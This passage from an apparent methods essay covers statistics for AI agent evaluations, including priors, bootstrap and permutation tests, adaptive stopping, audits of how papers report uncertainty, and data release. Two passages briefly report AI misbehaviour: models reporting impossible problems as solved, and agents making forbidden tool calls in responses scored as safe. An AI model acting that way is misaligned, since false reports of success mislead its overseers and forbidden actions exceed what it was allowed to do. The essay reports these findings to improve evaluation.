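Priors matter most when one of the possible outcomes never occurs in the data. In *SudoBench*, adding a list of permitted actions turned 30 of GLM 5.1's tasks from failures into successes and none from successes into failures, so the estimated conditional odds ratio is infinite, a problem statisticians call separation. A normal prior on $\beta$ with standard deviation 2.5 brings the most likely value of $\beta$ down to 3.9, an odds ratio of about 47. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the odds ratio to about 150. The data show only that the ratio is large, so the net gain of 67 percentage points is a better summary.

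*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) used the same prior for model effects on 25 engineering problems. The estimates were +3.89 for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra, and −3.98 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. The identical estimates suggest that the first two models solved every problem and the last two solved none. If so, the prior largely determined how far the estimates were from zero.

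A prior can also be too narrow. When Luettgau and colleagues analyzed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they gave the spread between coding and reasoning a prior with 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The two success rates, 47% and 84%, differ by 1.8 on that scale. Thousands of answers were enough to override the prior. With five runs per task, a similar prior on $\tau$ would pull the estimated effects for nearly all tasks toward the same value.

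This also limits their claim that hierarchical models need no correction for multiple comparisons. Partial pooling shrinks the most extreme of many estimates, which reduces false alarms. But the amount of shrinkage depends on the estimated spread, and the model doesn't guarantee any particular familywise error rate.

Simulating data from the prior before fitting the model reveals many bad priors. A normal prior with standard deviation 10 on the log-odds puts 65% of its weight on success rates below 1% or above 99%, though it may look neutral. A standard deviation of 1.5, which Pilditch's software uses by default for a group's average, spreads the success rates almost evenly.

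After fitting the model, the evaluator has to check that the computation worked. HiBayES runs four separate simulations of the posterior and checks that they agree and that each explored the full range of plausible values. A model can pass these checks and still describe the data badly. WAIC doesn't rule this out, since the better of two models may still fit badly.

Posterior predictive checks test the model's fit by generating new datasets from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one on features that matter for the conclusion. Luettgau and colleagues mention these checks but don't cover them. For agents, useful features include the number of tasks that always pass or always fail, the flip rate on plain reruns, and the largest drop on any task. If a perturbation breaks three tasks completely and doesn't affect the rest, a normal distribution of effects fits poorly, and the model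 may shrink the three real losses too much. Checking the largest drops would reveal this.

### Comparison with the bootstrap and permutation tests

The cluster bootstrap and the permutation test require fewer assumptions than a hierarchical model but answer fewer questions.

| | Hierarchical model | Cluster bootstrap | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Effects for tasks, agents and the average, with intervals | Interval for the average | P-value for no effect |
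| Main assumptions | Shape of the distributions, priors, independent runs | Many independent tasks | Independent tasks, arms interchangeable if there is no effect |
| No flips in one direction | Works, but depends on the prior | Interval cannot extend past zero | Valid, with low power |
| Effort | Model building and checking | A few lines of code | A few lines of code |

In simulations, bootstrap intervals cover the true difference too rarely when there are few tasks. On Arawjo's artificial datasets, some of them very lopsided, nominal 95% intervals for paired pass-or-fail results covered the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 tasks and 89% with 100. On samples from real benchmarks, coverage was 83% with 15 tasks and 96% with 100. The bootstrap may therefore be adequate with 100 ordinary tasks, but it is not with 15.

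Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also warn, in *Position*, that intervals based on the normal approximation are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but not for small, specialized ones. However, a Bayesian method is not automatically better with small samples. In Arawjo's simulations, Bowyer et al.'s Bayesian interval for paired data covered the true difference 97% of the time on average and 89% in the worst case, compared with 98% and 92% for Bonett and Price's simple adjustment. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

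The permutation test and the exact McNemar test gave identical results. Both had an average false alarm rate of 1% and detected real effects 28% of the time, compared with 33% for the mid-p test.

All these simulations used one run per task, and Arawjo leaves the validation of intervals for repeated runs to future work. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed, simulates repeated runs to compare five bootstrap schemes, and recommends resampling the inputs. The variance formula suggests why it would be a mistake to resample the runs within each task as well. The task averages already contain run noise, so resampling the runs would count most of that noise twice. With five runs per arm and the coding-agent values above, the interval would be about 28% too wide.

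Hierarchical models help most when data from some agents or tasks can improve estimates for others. Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models, which are closely related, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and got more precise estimates than methods that use no statistical model. In such a dataset, every language model's answers help to estimate the difficulty of each question. NIST notes that the added precision depends on extra assumptions. A paired experiment with one agent already removes task difficulty from the comparison, so a hierarchical model will usually add little precision to the estimate of the net effect. It is more useful for estimating effects on individual tasks or in many small groups.

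Fitting the model takes little compute compared with running agents, but it does take the analyst's time. The analyst can also make choices along the way, which is another reason to write down the model before seeing the results. If the model and the cluster bootstrap give clearly different net effects for a reasonably large set of tasks, the evaluator should look for a problem in the model.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

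A Bayesian evaluator can update the posterior after every run and stop when the estimate is precise enough. Pilditch's program *optstop* monitors the width of a 97% credible interval, both for each item and for the whole group. By default, it stops when the width falls below 5 points, or when further data has almost stopped narrowing the interval. When the success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the limit, because a few early failures could hide a rare but dangerous ability.

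Pilditch tested the program on nine evaluations of about 200 items with ten runs each. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and the score after stopping differed from the score from all the runs by an average of 0.6 points. For pass-or-fail results, it would have saved 59% to 84% of the runs.

The evaluations behind these savings may not all have produced estimates precise to within 5 points for new tasks. With 200 items, a 97% interval that narrow requires the items' success probabilities to have a standard deviation of no more than 16 points, and most benchmarks vary more than that. Some of the evaluations probably ended under the rule about diminishing returns, which applies when more runs of the same items would add little, even if the remaining uncertainty is large.

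Pilditch models pass-or-fail results with normally distributed log-odds, because in simulations this was computationally more reliable than the beta-binomial model that Luettgau and colleagues recommend for agents. Both models give each task its own success probability, so they allow for tasks that an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

Kher and colleagues' algorithm chooses which task to run next. It estimates how many tasks have a success probability above a chosen threshold, such as 95%, and picks the run expected to most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. It needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than equal allocation on two small sets of agent tasks (15 household tasks in a text simulation and 27 questions from GAIA). It saved few runs on a set of harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them the same way. The method suits an evaluator who wants to know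 how many tasks an agent still completes reliably after a perturbation.

If the prior and the model are right, the posterior remains valid when earlier results determine the next run, because the selection rule uses only data already in the model. However, a valid posterior doesn't control the false alarm rate. With a weak prior, stopping as soon as a 95% credible interval excludes zero has nearly the same effect as repeatedly checking an ordinary test, which gave 14% false alarms with five looks. Stopping once the interval reaches a fixed width is safer because the width depends much less on the direction of the effect.

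In a perturbation experiment, the evaluator should monitor the interval for the net effect and add runs to both arms together. An adaptive rule sends most of the later runs to unstable tasks. If those runs went mainly to one arm, any drift in the server or the model would look like a perturbation effect on the tasks where the evaluator is looking for one.

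## How often published agent results misreport uncertainty

Earlier sections described statistical mistakes in several papers on agents and language models, but those papers are not a random sample of the field. To say how common such mistakes are, we would need three separate rates: the share of papers that report no uncertainty, the share that report a type of uncertainty that doesn't match their claim, and the share that reach a conclusion a correct analysis would overturn.

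A paper can omit intervals and still reach a main conclusion that its data support. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 106 long tasks in business software and reported no intervals in its main results table. Claude Opus 4.7 completed four tasks (3.8%) and GPT-5.5 completed two (1.9%). That difference would not be significant under McNemar's test, whichever tasks the two models solved. The data still support the paper's main conclusion that even the best agents complete very few of these tasks, because the 95% interval for four successes in 106 runs is about 1% to 9%.

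### What the audits counted

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored how fully papers describe their evaluations. They chose eight well-known papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA, and four that introduced older static benchmarks, such as MMLU. One person reviewed each paper and its code repository once and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields: benchmark version, scaffold and environment, model settings, cost, and failure types. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. No agent paper disclosed what its runs cost or identified its software environment exactly.

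None of the five fields covers error bars, so the audit doesn't show how many papers lack them. The closest field covers model settings, including the seed and the number of runs per task. Agent papers scored slightly higher there than static ones, 0.56 against 0.50. Their lower overall score comes from the fields for benchmark version, cost and types of failure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap to the scaffold field, which applies only to agents, but removing that field would slightly lower the agent average, to 0.36. For two of the eight agent papers, the rater worked from the abstract and the repository's documentation, so some of their scores may be too low. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the audit a pilot and expect that a second rater would change a few scores.

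*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents collect facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers, does survey the use of error bars, briefly, in an appendix. It lists five influential agent benchmarks that report success rates without confidence intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. It notes that τ-bench does more by measuring whether agents succeed in repeated attempts, and BrowserGym by reporting uncertainty for its success rates. The team picked these benchmarks as examples, so they can't be used to estimate what percentage of benchmarks omit uncertainty. All five without intervals are also among Moghadasi and Ghaderi's eight, so the two surveys largely describe the same few famous papers.

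*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited software rather than papers, checking what 50 popular code repositories for training or evaluating agents do when a run crashes, a grader fails or an output is unreadable. None of them shows the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries the software drops failures without a visible count, in 11 it includes them in the score without reporting it, and in nine it logs them elsewhere. These figures are not a rate for published results, because researchers can still count crashes and report them in their papers, though they have to do so on their own initiative.

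A much larger review by Bean and colleagues (2025) covers 445 language-model benchmarks, but it is not a survey of agent experiments. None of these audits covers paired perturbation experiments, so there is no figure for how many of those misreport uncertainty.

### Intervals that answer a different question

Some benchmarks report intervals that reflect only variation between reruns of the same tasks, which makes them too narrow for claims about new tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several examples. MLE-bench and PaperBench give the standard error across repeated runs, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses the spread of runs within each task. OpenAI also resamples attempts within each problem in its system cards, and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing's list, too, consists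 of chosen examples, so it can't show how common the practice is.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues, if anything, understate what their intervals cover. They compute them by resampling the 100 genes in their benchmark, with one run per gene, and warn that the intervals do not capture variation between repeated runs. But if the runs are independent, the variation between genes already includes run noise. The intervals miss only noise that all the runs share, such as a change in the provider's model.

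Messing also estimates how much the usual standard errors, which treat the prompt wording, temperature and judge as fixed, understate uncertainty. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, three judge models classified each of 141 model responses as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures (50,760 calls). Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for 4%. In the May 2026 version of the paper, the usual standard errors are 40% to 60% smaller than the corrected ones across the examples. In a later version, they are 53% to 70% smaller for the safety and ideology examples.

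If a standard error is 40% too small, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 76% of the time. If it is 60% too small, coverage drops to about 57%. Collecting more data can lower coverage further. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes, the usual interval had close to 95% coverage with 100 matches but only about 78% with 2,000, because it had narrowed around the result for one judge and one prompt instead of the average over all judges and prompts.

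These percentages describe a handful of demonstrations, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* goes further than the evidence when it cites the 40% to 60% as a finding about "typical LLM evaluation pipelines". On MMLU, where a program rather than a judge checks the answers, Messing found that the usual intervals still covered the true accuracy 91% to 93% of the time.

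The percentages also don't apply to a paired perturbation experiment. If both arms use the same judge and wording, a harsh judge lowers both success rates, and much of the error cancels in the difference. The remaining error comes from variation in the perturbation's effect across judges and wordings, which could be large or small.

### When the conclusion changes

The closest evidence on whether published comparisons are reliable comes from Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers 22,198 runs of 17 models under six scaffolds. The published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. Messing's intervals also include task sampling error and allow for some models doing better with certain scaffolds, and they overlap for all 16 pairs.

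This does not show that a quarter of published comparisons are wrong, because neighbors on a leaderboard have the smallest gaps and requiring separate intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference. The result also depends on whether the claim is about one scaffold or models in general. Messing estimates that, beyond the differences that affect all models equally, a model's score varies across scaffolds with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which alone gives the gap between two models a standard error of about 5 points. Someone choosing a model for one particular scaffold can ignore this variation, but a general claim that one model is better has to account for it. Kotawala's finding that 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved also concerns leaderboard gaps, not the conclusions of papers.

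The only percentage for overturned conclusions comes from outside agent research. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who used language models to label texts and then tested hypotheses on the labels. For 31% of the hypotheses, varying the model, prompt or settings led to an incorrect conclusion. Text labeling differs too much from running agents for this figure to apply to agent results.

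Scoring rules can also change a conclusion. Masters and colleagues rescored published outputs under different rules. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two coding agents built on the same GPT-4o model differed in how often they submitted no patch: SWE-agent on 50 tasks and Agentless on four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 if they are left out. On τ-bench, a different rule for grading tool calls shifted scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A confidence interval does not cover such differences, because the same rule applies to every task in the sample.

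Masters and colleagues chose cases with at least two public scoring rules. Some of the effects of changing the rule were tiny, such as 0.6 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval. The largest change, from 34.2% to 13.3% on MLE-bench, comes from counting only gold medals instead of every above-median result. These rules measure different achievements, so the gap is a reason to state which one was used rather than evidence of a mistake.

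Standard errors also don't reveal when a developer reports only the best of several versions. Messing cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the top score. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true score. Messing projects that this would add 10 points to a model's rating with the typical number of human votes, and 41 points if a single language-model judge with a single prompt replaced the voters.

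### Two claims that did not survive replication

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) withdrew two of their own claims after repeating their training runs. They had fine-tuned an agent that operates websites from screenshots, aiming to correct one failure at a time, such as continuing to click after an order is complete.

One claimed learning curve came from a single series of runs, in which the share of test screens where the agent took the correct action rose from 47% to 82% as the number of training examples grew from 4 to 16. Repeating the experiment with three different sets of training data gave averages of 44%, 25% and 40% at successive training sizes, with no steady rise.

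The other claim was that training could not teach the agent to click a certain filter on a copy of the job site Indeed. It was based on the trained agent's failure on all 14 test screens. Agents from five new training runs succeeded on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of a new set of test screens, so results vary widely between runs and the earlier failure was bad luck.

Testing the finished agent again would not have exposed either mistake, because the same trained model gave the same result every time. Results varied with the choice of training data and from one training run to the next, so an evaluator has to repeat the training to test a claim about a training method.

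Sahu and Pandey then estimated how often comparing single runs would get the direction of an effect wrong. For a 7.7-point gain that another team had reported for an agent that operates Android phones, they assumed that training runs vary as much as in their own experiments on clicking. The gain would then appear as a loss 33% to 44% of the time, depending on the method of calculation. A standard deviation of 35 points in each arm reproduces the upper figure, because the difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 49 points, more than six times the gain.

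This calculation is hypothetical because Sahu and Pandey did not measure the variation in the other team's experiment, so it does not estimate how many published gains have the wrong sign. The risk of a wrong sign is usually far smaller when an evaluator reruns a fixed agent. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps of SWE-bench Verified. With that much noise, a true gain of 7.7 points on those tasks would almost never appear as a loss, but a true gain of 1 point would appear as a loss about a third of the time.

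Sahu and Pandey's own intervals are also too narrow. For the click on Indeed, they report a 95% interval of 44% to 63% for the success rate, but they pooled the test screens from all five training runs as if the screens were independent. Treating each run as one observation widens the interval to about 5% to 100%, which no longer clearly excludes the untrained agent's success rate of 5%.

### Cost as a reason for missing error bars

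The checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, asks whether a paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Two papers on agents answer no and give reasons. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which generated new, harder tasks in the customer-service domains of an existing benchmark, cites the cost of calling commercial models. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve a scientific model, and ran each agent once per task in its main experiments.

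Cost is a good reason not to repeat runs, but it does not justify leaving out error bars, because an interval for new tasks needs only one run per task. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, four agents on 25 tasks could use up to 9,600 GPU-hours, and a second round would double that. Zhang, Mei and colleagues also had to pay for every model call, and they computed their intervals from runs they already had.

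Confidence intervals would have supported Keren and colleagues' main finding. Gemini-3-Flash scored 82% to 94% on the existing benchmark and 28% to 61% on the new tasks, so the smallest gap between the two sets of scores is 21 points. If each score came from 50 tasks, the size of the smallest domain, the 95% interval for that gap would be about 4 to 38 points. Smaller gaps between models are less certain, since a success rate near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 points.

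Keren and colleagues add that one of their measures, the probability that all k attempts succeed, captures variation between runs. It does measure consistency, but an estimate of it also needs an interval. They report it for three attempts on the airline tasks, so they already had the repeated runs needed to estimate run noise for those tasks.

Missing intervals matter more in the study by Zhong and colleagues. Claude Opus improved on the best published results by an average of 10.4% across 20 benchmarks, but gains of 64.4% and 46.4% on two of them account for more than half of that average. Even if the other 18 gains had been identical, a 95% interval over benchmarks would run from about 3% to 18%. Claude Sonnet's average was 9.6%, so it is unclear from these data which is better, and Zhong and colleagues sensibly decline to rank the agents.

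They claim that agents beat the published best result on every benchmark. The claim uses the best of four agents on each benchmark, and the best of four equally noisy results is on average about one standard deviation too high. The three smallest gains, between 1.1% and 1.5%, could therefore be noise. Repeating the winning runs on those three benchmarks would test the claim at a small fraction of the original cost. Zhong and colleagues repeated their runs four times on each of six benchmarks, which is a reasonable way to measure run noise on a limited budget.

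### Recurring errors and their repairs

Most of the errors in this table have come up in earlier sections.

| Error | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No interval or test | A gap of two tasks can look like a real difference | Compute a paired interval from the existing runs |
| Interval based only on reruns | Too narrow for claims about new tasks | Resample tasks, keeping each task's runs together |
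| Separate intervals for paired arms | Real effects go unnoticed | Give one interval for the paired difference |
| Repeats or related results treated as independent | P-values are too small | Use the unit that the claim generalizes over |
| No rerun control | Ordinary flips look like effects of the perturbation | Run the baseline twice |
| Noise and effect on different scales | The effect looks many times too large | Express both per task or both per benchmark |
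| Many tests, few reported | False alarms look like findings | Name the main test in advance and correct for the rest |
| Crashed runs dropped | The arm that crashes more looks better than it is | Count crashes that the agent caused as outcomes |
| Best of several versions reported | The score is too high | Run the winner again and report the new score |
| Normal approximation with few tasks | Intervals are often too narrow | Use mid-p and Bonett and Price's interval |

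### What a paper should release

A reader cannot redo a paired test from the two success rates alone. In the running example, the same two rates are compatible with exact p-values from 0.016 (seven broken pairs and none rescued) to 0.51 (45 broken and 38 rescued). The counts in the four transition cells determine the p-value, and publishing them takes almost no effort.

Other analyses need more detail. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template for recording the settings of an evaluation. Masters and colleagues propose a "rollout card", which keeps the full record of each run together with the scoring rule and a list of what the score leaves out. For a paired perturbation experiment, their proposals and the problems in earlier sections suggest releasing:

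- one row per run, with the task, arm, repeat number, seed, launch, start time and outcome
- how each run ended (finished, crashed, timed out or skipped) and the rule for retries
- the rule for pairing runs, the group each task belongs to, such as its repository, and any excluded tasks
- the full text of the prompts and the perturbation, including every wording tried
- the versions of the benchmark, scaffold and tools, with a digest (a fingerprint of the exact contents) for the software environment
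- the model's name, its sampling settings and the date of the runs, since a provider can change the model behind a name
- the grader's code or prompt, with the outputs it graded
- the analysis code and a list of all comparisons made, with the planned ones marked

The first three items are enough to run McNemar's test, a cluster bootstrap, a permutation test or a hierarchical model. Full transcripts let readers ask questions that the original team did not. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed the released results of the GAP safety benchmark, in which 4,855 responses had counted as safe based on the agent's text. In 1,002 of them (21%), the agent had also made a forbidden tool call.

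If privacy or licensing prevents a team from publishing transcripts, a rollout card records what the team removed and why. The team can usually still publish the table with one row per run, because it seldom contains anything sensitive.
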